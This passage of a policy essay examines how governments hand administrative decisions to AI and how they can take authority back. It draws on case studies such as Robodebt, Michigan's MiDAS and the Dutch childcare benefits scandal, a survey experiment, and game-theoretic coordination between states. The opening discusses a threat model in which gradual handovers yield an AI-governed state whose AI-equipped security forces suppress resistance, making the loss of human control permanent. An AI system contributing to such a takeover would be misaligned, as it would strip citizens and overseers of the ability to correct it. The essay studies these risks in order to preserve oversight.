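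*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that Kulveit and colleagues think many small handovers could lead to an effective state, governed by AI, in which democratic participation no longer works. In this scenario, people might want to rebel, but security forces equipped with AI would stop them, and the loss would be global and permanent.

This conclusion goes far beyond the example of the 20 agencies. A government that automated every benefit and permit would still depend on taxpayers as long as most people had jobs. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) follows a similar path, from individual officials' decisions, through the structure of agencies, to how citizens influence government. It too assumes much more capable AI, which performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. It also considers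 the opposite danger, that powerful AI in private hands could leave the state too weak to govern.

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. The scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In a benefits agency, for instance, faster decisions might attract more claims, which would require more automation. But feedback can also slow a change, as when wrongful refusals lead to protests and parliament restricts the system. Jedlička adds that a uniform worldwide slide is unlikely because institutions differ so much between countries, and that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom try to get it back, a response called reactance.

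Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when rioters destroyed threshing machines. These show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance changes the outcome, since he says the direct impact of both was often short-lived. He thinks today's workers may do better because many are highly skilled and better placed to organise, as screenwriters did when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. People on housing benefit have fewer of these advantages, because they do not share a workplace and cannot go on strike against an agency that pays their rent.

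Some of the mechanisms Jedlička adds would also make a handover harder to reverse, including path dependence and the growth of a group who would defend the AI industry because their jobs depend on it. He concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, that a government which suppressed the unrest might end up stronger, and that people could still lose control permanently. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes and does not present his framework as a complete predictive model.

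The first premise still holds, with exceptions. Jedlička is right that governments differ, and the Emirates do set a target of 50% for the total. But counting handovers towards that target doesn't show whether agencies could take the work back.

Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Jedlička examined who shares staff or suppliers with whom, so whether the second premise holds in a given country is still an open question. Anyone with access to the contracts and staff lists could answer it. It would be easier to make the third premise false than to argue against it, because a parliament could assign someone next month to track what the handovers add up to.

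Of the premises, Jedlička weakens the fourth most. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a government could stop needing its citizens, but their argument requires citizens to stay fairly passive, or the security forces to succeed, for long enough to make the change permanent. A long period in which a government cannot go back quickly requires neither condition, and is reason enough to keep count of the handovers.

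### Would voters correct the course?

Voters can correct a government's course only if they know that something has gone wrong. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) doubts that they always would, and uses imperial China to explain why. After a major rebellion, the Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders to commanders faster than the civil service could. The eunuchs later gained the authority to decide which reports reached the emperor first. Their power eventually exceeded the chancellor's, although the emperor kept the formal right to decide throughout. An AI system that ranks and summarises files similarly influences what the person in charge sees.

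Niu then compares countries between 2016 and 2024. Those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu calls the comparison a plausibility probe and does not claim to measure how safe the systems are. A capable administration may have fewer failures, or it may fix them before outsiders notice. A voter who has read about no failures cannot tell which is true.

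Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react when someone tells them about the risks. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in a British sample recruited from an online panel. Each participant read three short descriptions, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail, and had to imagine that the country's system worked that way. For each topic, participants saw one of five versions, chosen at random. In one, people did the work. In another, AI did it and brought benefits such as faster decisions. The other three described the same benefits but added a problem: the state had become dependent on the AI, people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or nobody could tell how it reached them.

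After each description, participants answered questions about their trust in government and their sense of losing control, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Average trust in government | Average sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, with its benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, with its benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |

Answers above the midpoint of the control scale indicate a feeling of lost control. Their share was 45.4% when people did the work and 81.6% when the description mentioned dependency. Descriptions that mentioned either of the other two problems had similar effects. In all three versions, about two-thirds of participants or slightly more wanted the state to use less AI.

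The results for welfare alone are less clear. Dependency raised the sense of lost control by 1.20 points, but trust fell by only 0.24 points, a drop that could be due to chance. People may already expect little from the welfare system, or they may value a faster decision there more than elsewhere. The experiment was not designed to tell these explanations apart.

In the tax and welfare versions, participants read that the agency had laid off many officials, that the remaining staff could not find the cause of a systematic error, and that experts considered a return to manual work nearly impossible. Some participants may have reacted more to the layoffs or the error than to dependency itself. The participants were not a random sample of the population, and they were responding to an imaginary government after a few minutes' reading. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond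 differently to a real system. They did not ask participants how they would vote.

Even so, the contrast between the versions suggests that public opinion may turn against handovers too late. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success". At the start of a handover, people hear about the benefits and their trust rises a little, which encourages the government to continue. The version that alarmed participants described a state that had already lost its experts. If real voters behave similarly, they will support handovers while going back is easy and oppose them once it has become difficult.

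Voters may not get a clear chance to say so in any case. A general election is also about taxes, hospitals and schools, and a party that promised to rehire benefits officials would have to find the money. Dutch campaigners got rid of voting machines without waiting for an election, but they had one visible machine to attack and a defect they could show on television. A campaign against twenty handovers in twenty agencies would have much less to show.

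Suppose a party does win on a promise to bring all 20 agencies back. The reserve of 200 officials can run two agencies at a time while they recruit and train permanent staff. If each pair takes six months, the programme takes five years, as long as a British parliament can last. Peterson's model suggests the government might stop before finishing. Voters could eventually correct course, but they would do it sooner and at less cost if someone published the figures while the agencies still had their own officials.

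### What a government-wide check would record

Agencies already hold most of the figures that such a check needs. Somebody has to combine them, counting each official only once and tracing each system back to the model it runs on.

| What to record | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions at each stage | Count decisions, separately for each benefit, licence or tax | Millions of permit renewals can hide a few thousand refusals of residence |
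| Time to restore manual work | Use the results of fallback drills, some with several agencies at once | Each agency's result assumes that it has the reserve to itself |
| Shared suppliers | List the model, data centre and main data sources behind each system | Two products with different names may use the same model |
| Officials still able to decide | Keep one list of names, with the date when each last decided a real case | Several agencies may count the same person |
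| Serious failures | Count those that agencies fixed internally as well as those that became public | Fewer published failures may mean only that fewer became public |

In the example, 20 agencies would each report that they could call on 100 officials. A clerk who added up the reports would conclude that the government had 2,000 officials to call on, but the list of names would contain only 200.

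The Emirates' control tower, which logs what each federal agent does, could help fill in the first row, but it would not show whether anyone could take over the work. Registers can also be badly incomplete, as the Dutch one was. A finance ministry could make a register more complete by refusing to pay for any system missing from it.

The figures are most useful in combination. For each model, the checker adds up the officials that agencies would need if the supplier withdrew it, and divides the total by the number available:

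officials needed ÷ officials available.

With one shared model, the ratio is 2,000 ÷ 200 = 10. With two models and ten agencies on each, it is 5 for each model. A government can lower the ratio by keeping more officials, using more suppliers, or reducing the number of decisions that cannot wait. If ten of the 20 agencies could extend existing awards and manage with 30 officials each, the number of officials needed would fall from 2,000 to 1,300, and the ratio with one shared model would fall to 6.5.

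A government could then refuse to let another agency rely on a model whose ratio is above 1. This would turn a general worry about accumulation into a rule that allows some handovers. Without such a number, anyone could use that worry to oppose any handover, including one that would get people their money sooner.

However, the rule would be too strict if it applied to every decision. The reserve of 200 covers two agencies, so the third to adopt a shared model would have to wait, even if it only renewed parking permits. The calculation should include only decisions where a delay would make someone lose income, a home or the right to stay in the country. It should also allow for agencies that can hire and train people before the delay does harm.

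The body responsible for spreading AI through government should not also run the check, because a high ratio would be evidence against its own programme. An audit office that reports to parliament is a better choice. It should report before the annual budget, because that is when ministers decide how many posts to cut. An attacker could use the full details to work out which model to disable, so the office could publish only the totals and give suppliers' names to a parliamentary committee in private.

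Parliament will learn more from several years of these reports than from one. Suppose that withdrawing the most widely used model would require 1,000 officials to take over its decisions, and that the number still able to do so has fallen from 2,000 to 1,700 and then to 1,400. No agency has done anything alarming, and the government could still cope today. At the same rate, though, only 800 of these officials will be left in two years, which is too few. Parliament can still keep the other 600 from leaving.

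## Taking authority back

A government that has kept enough officials can withdraw a faulty system, but someone still has to order the withdrawal. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed hundreds of thousands of benefit claimants for debts that many of them did not owe. The government had legal advice before the scheme started that the method was unlawful, and it had staff who knew how to calculate debts properly, but it used the method for more than four years.

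Switching off the software does not correct its past decisions, so an authority needs a procedure that covers those as well as new claims.

### Eight steps

| Step | Who acts | What usually delays it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the fault | Front-line staff, claimants and their lawyers, tribunals, auditors | Each complaint looks like an isolated case, and managers keep bad news to themselves |
| 2. Suspend new decisions | The head of the agency, or an outside body with the legal power | The budget already counts on the savings |
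| 3. Switch to the fallback | Operations managers and reserve officials | Too few trained people, or files they cannot read |
| 4. Freeze enforcement of past decisions | The agency and everyone who collects money for it | Collectors need separate instructions, and nobody sends them |
| 5. Find the people affected | Data staff, with an auditor checking their method | Missing records, old addresses, too narrow a definition of the fault |
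| 6. Decide their cases again | Officials who had no part in the first decision | The number of cases, and evidence that no longer exists |
| 7. Compensate | The finance ministry, the legislature or a court | Disputes over who is liable and what each person lost |
| 8. Redesign or abandon | The legislature, the minister and the agency | Unfinished inquiries and the supplier's contract |

Suppose the housing benefit system misreads the mooring fees of houseboat residents, who submit 10,000 claims a year, or about 200 a week. When an official notices the fault, the head of the agency can suspend the system for those claims alone, and four officials can take them over. If nobody yet knows how far the fault extends, she needs to suspend it for more claims.

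The agency should freeze enforcement on the day of the suspension. If the system has also billed some residents for overpayments they never received, the agency has to stop its own deductions and recall the debts from any collection firm. Otherwise bailiffs working from last month's list will keep visiting those residents to collect.

How quickly the agency can find everyone whose claim must be decided again depends on what it chose to record years earlier. After two years, the system has decided 20,000 houseboat claims. If the files contain a code for houseboats, a search takes minutes, and ten officials can decide the claims again in 40 weeks. If houseboats are recorded only as "other housing", the officials must go through all 200,000 decisions in that category, which takes nearly eight years at the same rate.

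The agency can correct some faults faster. If a single rule was wrong, corrected software can rerun the past cases overnight, and officials need only check a random sample. The agency can also pay a provisional amount first and settle the details afterwards, which helps a tenant who is behind with the rent. It should write to every affected person it finds rather than wait for them to apply, because people who believed the original letter don't know they have a claim.

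### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) records how public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused or cancelled 61 automated systems. The team at the Data Justice Lab asked researchers and campaigners in each country for examples, then searched news reports and official documents. The main research ran from February to September 2020. The team also studied 12 of the systems in detail and interviewed 23 people.

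Public bodies stopped 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot, and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed before any known use, many of them on police facial recognition. Only 12 of the 61 systems dealt with welfare and benefits, so the list covers much more than administrative decisions.

| Factor in the cancellation | Number of systems |
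|---|---|
| Government doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |

The average system had 2.4 factors against it, counting some rarer ones such as procurement problems, so the totals don't show which factor was decisive in any one case. For example, a newspaper report might lead to a lawsuit, which might lead officials to check whether the system works.

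In nine of the 19 cases classed as "legal action", city councils passed bans. Redden and colleagues count ten legal challenges, of which eight succeeded, one was still pending, and one ended when the authority dropped the system before the hearing.

The list contains only systems that somebody stopped, so eight successes out of ten does not show that litigation usually works. If claimants had brought 100 cases and lost 90, those 90 systems would still be running and would not appear on the list. The method probably also exaggerates the role of the press and campaigners, because the researchers found many of the cases through them. A system that an agency quietly dropped after a bad test would be hard to find. To learn what makes withdrawal more likely, a researcher would have to compare faulty systems that continued with faulty systems that stopped.

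Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, but it still shows what can happen. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested predictive policing software for four years, invited an independent review and then dropped the software before full adoption, as Amsterdam did with its pilot. Indiana had a much harder time after its system denied thousands of people food stamps, medical cover and other benefits. The supplier still expected the state to honour the contract, and the two fought a long and expensive court battle.

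### Robodebt

Australia's benefits department had compared claimants' reported earnings with tax records for years. The comparison produced about 300,000 mismatches a year, and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the most serious. From July 2016, after pilots in 2015, an automated system handled the mismatches instead. The government expected it to send up to 20,000 notices a week.

The fault lay in how the scheme used annual income. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had figures for longer periods, so the system divided them equally across the fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing for the other half and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She has claimed correctly and owes nothing. But averaging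 gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have been overpaid by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed, and the system bills her for A$5,850.

The software did this arithmetic correctly. Officials and ministers had chosen to treat an average as proof of a debt and to require claimants who disagreed to find old payslips. Some claimants had to pay while still contesting the debt. A more accurate program would have made the same mistake, because the tax data did not show when people earned the money.

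Warnings reached the government early. A lawyer confirmed to the later inquiry that officials would leave unfavourable legal advice in draft. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that the department reassess the debts, write clearer letters and evaluate the scheme before expanding it. A Senate committee then recommended suspending the scheme. Members of the appeals tribunal also rejected debts based on averages, but the tribunal did not publish these first-instance decisions, and the department continued the scheme.

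Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, backed a lawsuit that began in February 2019. That November the government conceded in a second case that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and it stopped raising debts from averaging alone. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

Redress came in several rounds:

- In May 2020 the government promised to refund 470,000 debts. It had repaid A$224 million to more than 145,000 people by the end of July, and paid most of the remaining refunds late that year.
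- In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a first settlement. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* explains that claimants received the equivalent of interest on their money, in September 2022. The total was A$112 million, or about A$280 each for some 400,000 people.
- In October 2022 a new government cancelled the debts of 197,000 people whose cases were still under review.
- On 23 June 2026 the court approved a second settlement, worth A$475 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments. People who chose an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

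The second settlement followed a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, which heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, notes that the first settlement did not take account of what the commission later uncovered. In her preface, reprinted in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, Commissioner Catherine Holmes described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. Claimants who had settled for interest could now argue that officials had knowingly harmed them. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it referred nobody for prosecution.

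Total redress comes to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. Of this, A$1.76 billion is cancelled or refunded debt that the government had never been entitled to collect. Net loss is a better measure of the cost to the state. The state lost roughly A$1.2 billion on a scheme that ministers had expected to save A$1.7 billion. It had spent A$606 million on the scheme by September 2019, and it later repaid A$751 million of the A$785 million it had recovered. The loss also includes the two settlements and up to A$73.5 million for lawyers and administration.

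Several recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would speed up the first steps of a withdrawal. Front-line staff would have an open way to report problems, and managers would have to respond. Officials would have to get draft legal advice finalised within three months of receiving it, or record why they had not. Senior officials would see important tribunal rulings, and the public could read them. Staff would not collect a debt while somebody was disputing it, unless a law expressly allowed them to.

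### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' answers with employers' records and sent claimants an online questionnaire when the two differed. If a claimant did not reply in time, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud without any official reading the file. Many people had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked the account where the questionnaire was posted.

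As in Australia, the software was only part of the cause. Managers had decided that a claimant's silence was enough to establish fraud, and had cut about 400 jobs around the time of the launch. State law set the penalty at up to four times the disputed benefit, so someone with a supposed overpayment of $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

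Claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August. It returned fraud decisions to people but kept MiDAS for its other work. Redden and colleagues attribute the change to the lawsuit and to pressure from the federal government. In 2017 the legislature made manual fraud assessments mandatory.

The state later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and reversed 93% of them. It had refunded about $21 million by August 2017, but the refunds did not compensate people who had gone bankrupt or lost their homes in the meantime. A separate lawsuit for damages began in September 2015. The state argued that the claimants had sued too late and that it could not be made to pay damages for breaching its own constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second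 in July 2022. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, seven years after it stopped the automated findings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax administration checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 a model scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority later found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

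The model influenced which parents officials examined, but not how much those parents had to repay. The amounts came from a strict reading of the law, under which a parent who could not prove payment of a small personal contribution lost the entire benefit for the year. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading for years. Managers added to the harm by treating whole groups of parents as suspects because they used the same childcare agency. In 2014 officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families this way, without relying on the model.

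In March 2017 a legal adviser inside the tax administration wrote that it had wronged those families and should compensate them. Her memo had no effect at the time, and parliament did not learn of it until 2020. The National Ombudsman published similar criticism in August 2017. The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019, and the first of the 300 families received compensation that December. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a year later, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

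The government had meanwhile offered €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. The flat sum was meant to be quick to pay, but it eventually attracted more than 60,000 applicants, far more than the government had planned for, and officials had to check whether each one qualified. By 2022 the government expected to spend over €5 billion. Parents with losses above €30,000 needed a further assessment, and thousands were still waiting for one in 2025.

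### Stops that courts ordered

Courts have also stopped systems without first establishing how often the systems were wrong. In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled people, which nurses had set using their own judgement. Some people with severe disabilities lost several hours of care a day. During the litigation, it emerged that the software had mishandled conditions such as cerebral palsy. But a state judge barred the algorithm in May 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice and a chance to comment. The state tried to bring it back under an emergency rule, but the judge blocked that too.

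In Idaho, a formula introduced in 2011 cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A federal judge ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* in March 2016 that the formula violated the constitutional right to due process. The state had discarded many records because of errors and built the formula from a small, unreliable set that remained. Interim orders protected earlier budgets during the case, and a settlement in January 2017 required the state to develop a new method.

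SyRI, a Dutch system, combined data from several government bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The court did not have to find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone to reach this ruling, and the government did not appeal.

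A ruling on the legal basis can be quicker than one on accuracy because claimants don't need access to thousands of files. But it may leave the fault in the algorithm uncorrected. If a state loses because it failed to consult the public, it can hold a consultation and bring back the same algorithm.

### How the cases compare

| Case | From warning to stop | From stop to redress | Who forced the stop | Could staff still decide? |
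|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Almost 3 years from public criticism | About 1 year for most refunds; over 6 for the main damages | Claimants, through the courts | Yes, but far fewer cases |
| MiDAS | About 4 months from the federal lawsuit; 22 from launch | About 2 years for refunds; 7 for agreed damages | The federal government and a lawsuit | Yes, after job cuts |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 2 years from the Ombudsman's report | 2 months for the first families; over 5 years for others | The Council of State, under public pressure | Yes; officials had decided throughout |
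| Arkansas | Over 2 years from the first cuts | New method in 2019 | A state court | Yes; nurses had set hours before |
| Idaho | Nearly 5 years from the first cuts, with interim protection | Settlement after 10 months | A federal court | Yes, using earlier budgets |
| SyRI | About 2 years from the lawsuit | The case was not about individual payments | A Dutch court | Yes; it only flagged people |

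The shortest recorded time to stop a system is four months, for MiDAS, counted from a lawsuit. Counted the same way, Robodebt took nine months. In both cases the government changed course fairly soon after a serious legal challenge, and most of the delay came before that challenge. People with low incomes first had to realise that the decision was wrong, find a lawyer and discover that others had the same problem.

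Agencies withdrew authority faster when somebody outside the agency could put real pressure on it, whereas the Australian Ombudsman could only recommend changes. They also moved faster when they could stop one function without closing the whole service, as Michigan did when it kept MiDAS but returned fraud findings to officials. Expected savings probably slowed the Australian withdrawal, although Michigan had also cut jobs and still stopped sooner.

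Six well-known cases cannot prove any of these causes, because they come from different legal systems and several factors changed at once. The last column shows that staff could still decide in all six cases, but this is weak evidence that fallback capacity is common. An agency that had lost its staff might never have stopped its system, and then it would not be in the table. Denmark's EFI and Canada's Phoenix are examples of governments needing experienced people they no longer had.

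The cases show that a government with spare capacity may still not act, which strengthens the argument for letting an outside body suspend a system.

### Why redress takes years

A minister can stop a system with one instruction, but redress has to be worked out for each person. Refunds are the easier part of redress if the same legal fault affects every decision. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging did not prove the debts, it could refund them without establishing what each person had earned. That is why it paid most refunds within about a year.

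Damages take longer to assess because the same wrong bill affects people differently. One person borrows the money from a sister, while another loses her flat. If an assessor needs three hours per person to establish what happened, 125,000 people would take 375,000 hours. A hundred assessors working full time would need about two years, even if nobody appealed.

A fixed payment avoids most of that work but gives some people too much and others too little. Letting claimants choose, as the second Robodebt settlement does, is a reasonable compromise. SBS reports that 125,000 people had registered, so the A$475 million comes to about A$3,800 each. The agreement allows up to A$60 million more for administration. If the Dutch government had paid the clearest cases automatically and kept individual assessment for larger losses, it might have reached badly affected families sooner.

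Requiring people to apply for compensation saves the state money, partly because many don't apply. Robodebt affected more than 440,000 people, though some may not have been eligible for the new compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) said that people would receive nothing unless they registered by 6 March 2026, though the administrators accepted late registrations until 15 May. Someone who had moved house, or who threw away official letters because the last one had frightened her, could easily miss both dates.

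Other laws can then reduce the payment. Compensation may count as income, which could lower a person's current benefit, and creditors may seize it. *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, from Australia's Department of Social Services, announces legislation to stop the compensation from counting as income and to stop other public schemes from reclaiming part of it. The first payments should arrive before the end of 2026, but the income tax exemption is due before the end of the 2026–27 financial year. The Dutch government had to pause debt collection temporarily so that creditors did not take the €30,000. An authority could draft these exemptions before launching a system, when nobody is waiting for compensation.

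Incentives also favour slow redress. While a faulty system is still running, it produces new complaints and headlines every week, which gives the minister a reason to stop it. Once it has stopped, delays in redress mainly hurt the people waiting for it. A law could change this by charging the agency penalty interest for every month past a deadline, or by making it pay a provisional sum if it misses the deadline.

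### Harms that money cannot undo

Some people did not live to receive a refund. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the royal commission linked at least three known suicides to Robodebt. Felicity Button, a lead claimant, said people had lost family members, divorced or gone bankrupt, and said of the lasting damage to mental health that "we can never compensate for that". In Michigan, people lost their homes and could not buy them back with refunds that came several years later.

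Children bear some of the harm. Statistics Netherlands found that more than 1,000 children of parents affected by the childcare benefits scandal had been taken into care between 2015 and 2020. This does not prove that the scandal caused the removals, and a later study by the same office did not find that it had made such measures more likely. But compensating parents later cannot give back the years a child spent in a home that was short of food or full of arguments.

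People who fear another bill may also stop claiming money they are entitled to. An agency would find this hard to measure, since a person who never applies leaves no file, and the agency can easily mistake the fall in claims for a saving.

Most of this damage builds up while the agency is still collecting, so freezing enforcement early is unusually good value. If an agency pauses collection of £10 million in disputed debts for six months, at 4% interest the delay costs it about £200,000. It can resume collection if the debts are sound, and if they are false, it has spared people six months of deductions and calls from debt collectors for less than the cost of a single serious lawsuit.

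## Deciding whether to act alone or with other jurisdictions

None of the governments in those six cases needed another country's consent to stop its system. A government that shares a system with its neighbours, or has promised them to run its own in a certain way, may need that consent. Cooperation can therefore make a handover harder to reverse, so a government needs to know what it would gain from cooperating.

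People who favour coordination often fear that being careful alone would put any state at too great a disadvantage. Whether they are right depends on what a careful state loses when another state is careless.

### Three games about fallback capacity

Suppose two states have each handed a class of decisions to an AI system, and each now chooses whether to keep its fallback capacity or drop it. If both keep it, each gets 3 points, and if both drop it, each gets 2. Points stand for everything a state cares about, including money and service to claimants. If only one drops it, the scores depend on the kind of decision.

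| Game | Only this state drops | Only this state keeps | What a careful state needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 | A binding agreement |
| Assurance game | 2.5 | 1 | Confidence that the other state will keep its fallback |
| Independent choices | 2 | 3 | Nothing from the other state |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by dropping its fallback whatever the other state does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if the other keeps its fallback, and 2 instead of 1 if the other drops it. Both therefore drop it and get 2 each, although both would prefer 3. Promising to keep the fallback does not help, because breaking the promise gains a point. A binding agreement works if the penalty for dropping the fallback is more than one point, or more than two if inspectors catch only half of violations.

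States that deal with each other every year may keep their fallbacks without a treaty. A state that drops its fallback gains one point in the first year, but if the other state then drops its own, the first loses a point in every later year. By the third year it is worse off overall. This deters a state only if the other would notice, and a government can cut its reserve of officials without announcing it.

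In the assurance game, a state wants to keep its fallback as long as the other does, because 3 is better than 2.5. If the other drops its fallback, however, keeping one's own pays only 1 instead of 2. Let p be the chance that the other state keeps its fallback. The expected points are

1 + 2p for keeping and 2 + 0.5p for dropping,

so keeping is better when p is above two-thirds. Neither state has to threaten the other. They need evidence about each other, such as published results of fallback drills.

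When neither state's choice affects the other's payoff, each state gets a payoff of 3 for keeping the fallback and 2 for dropping it. If a government drops it anyway, the reason is domestic, perhaps a finance ministry that wants the savings, and a treaty would be an indirect way to address it.

Most benefits, permits and local taxes belong in this last group. If Norway dismissed everyone who could decide housing claims by hand, tenants in England would not have to wait longer for decisions on their own claims.

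Pensions for people who have worked in two countries are closer to the assurance game. Each pension office needs the other's record of contributions. If the software fails, pensioners still get their money as long as both offices have kept staff who can look up records and answer letters. If only one office has kept such staff, its letters will go unanswered. The other office saves some salaries, but neither can finish these cases.

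States face a prisoner's dilemma only if a careless state gains at a careful one's expense. This could happen with entry permits in an area without internal border checks. A state that dismissed the officials who examine doubtful applications would save their salaries, while some of the people it wrongly admitted would travel on to its neighbours.

### Competition and imitation

Countries can compete on speed without dropping the fallback, because reserve officials do not slow down a system that is working. Such competition is the usual reason for expecting a prisoner's dilemma more widely, since a country that registers companies in an hour may attract firms from one that takes a week. That is a reason to adopt fast software. Reserve officials could put a country at a disadvantage only through their cost. If a fallback costs £2 million a year and the agency decides 50,000 applications in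 that time, it adds £40 to each. Few firms would choose a country to save £40, and an importer that loses money every day it lacks a licence might pay that much for the reassurance of a fallback.

Competition between states could weaken their tests more than their fallbacks, which they have no reason to compete over. A three-month shadow run delays the launch by three months, and a minister may find that hard to accept if a neighbouring country has already announced its own service. An agreement on minimum tests would help in that case.

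The evidence that governments feel such pressure is weak. Al Olama, the Emirati minister, said that a country which accepts AI safeguards is worse off if its adversary refuses them. Gulf News reports that he was speaking of global safeguards and wanted countries to start with the most extreme risks, particularly autonomous weapons. His remark is therefore weak evidence of pressure over benefits or permits. In *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*, Al Hammadi quotes a Deloitte partner who thinks Abu Dhabi could become the "world's first AI-native government". Deloitte had been presenting its AI products at a government showcase there, so this is better evidence of how a supplier appeals to a customer's pride than of a race between states.

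The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) finds that cross-border involvement in governments' AI strategies remains limited. Governments may see little need to involve each other, or they may have neglected the problem. A better test of the effect of competition would compare agencies whose neighbours had launched a faster service with similar agencies whose neighbours had not. If the first group cut more tests or dismissed more officials, competition would be a likely cause.

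Governments may also copy a famous programme even when they gain nothing by competing. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, call the Emirates' plan reckless and predict that other governments will feel pressure to follow it, because the country presents itself as a global digital model. They wrote in the month the plan was announced, too early for any government to have followed it, and they give no example of one that felt pressure to do so.

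Governments can have good reasons to copy each other. In Arthur's model, for instance, each user makes a system more valuable to the next. That could justify buying the same software as a neighbour, but not dismissing the officials who can work without it. Bad examples can also deter governments, and Ramos and Stojmenova Duh themselves use the Australian and Dutch scandals as warnings. If the problem is that ministers copy an announcement before anyone knows the results, publishing the results would address it more directly than a treaty.

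### People abroad and common suppliers

Some decisions fall mainly on people who cannot vote in the country that makes them. A Serbian student whom Norway refuses a visa has no member of the Norwegian parliament to complain to, and the government loses no votes by ignoring her. This is a good argument for countries to adopt common rules on notice, reasons and appeals, but a weaker one for common software. She needs reasons she can understand and an official she can reach from Belgrade, and Norway can provide both whichever system it uses.

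Countries that share records need to cooperate more closely. If one of them wrongly reports a passport as stolen, border guards in all the others may stop its owner. Correcting the record in one country is not enough if the others have already copied it.

Common technical standards would also help people who use an AI agent to deal with a foreign office. The World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, want international rules for proving whom an agent represents and what it may do. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, a World Bank specialist rated existing systems as strong at identifying the person who approves an action, but a way to confirm that the agent may take that action is still "to be built". With a common standard, a pensioner with rights in three countries would need one proof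 instead of a different one for each, and each country could still decide her claim in its own way. The standard would become harder to change as more countries adopted it, so they would do well to keep it short.

States also have reason to talk to each other because they depend on the same suppliers. If a supplier withdraws a model that twenty countries use, they will all need a replacement at the same time, which is the shared-model failure on a larger scale. A small country can also do little on its own to delay the withdrawal. If it cost the supplier £10 million to keep an old model running for another year, a country that pays £3 million a year for the model would be unlikely to fund the extension alone, but ten countries could pay £1 million each.

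The jurisdictions do not need to buy the same model to do this for each other in future. Each can put the same notice period and the same right to buy an extension into its own contract. Buying one model together might get them a lower price, but it would bring back the risk that they all fail at once. Choosing different models and testing one another's as spares would be more useful.

### The case for separate paths

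The countries in the OECD's working group have different laws and traditions, and the group's members write in *Governing with agentic AI* that they do not expect agentic AI to develop the same way in each country. When decisions affect only people within a country, these differences are useful because the countries' approaches can be compared.

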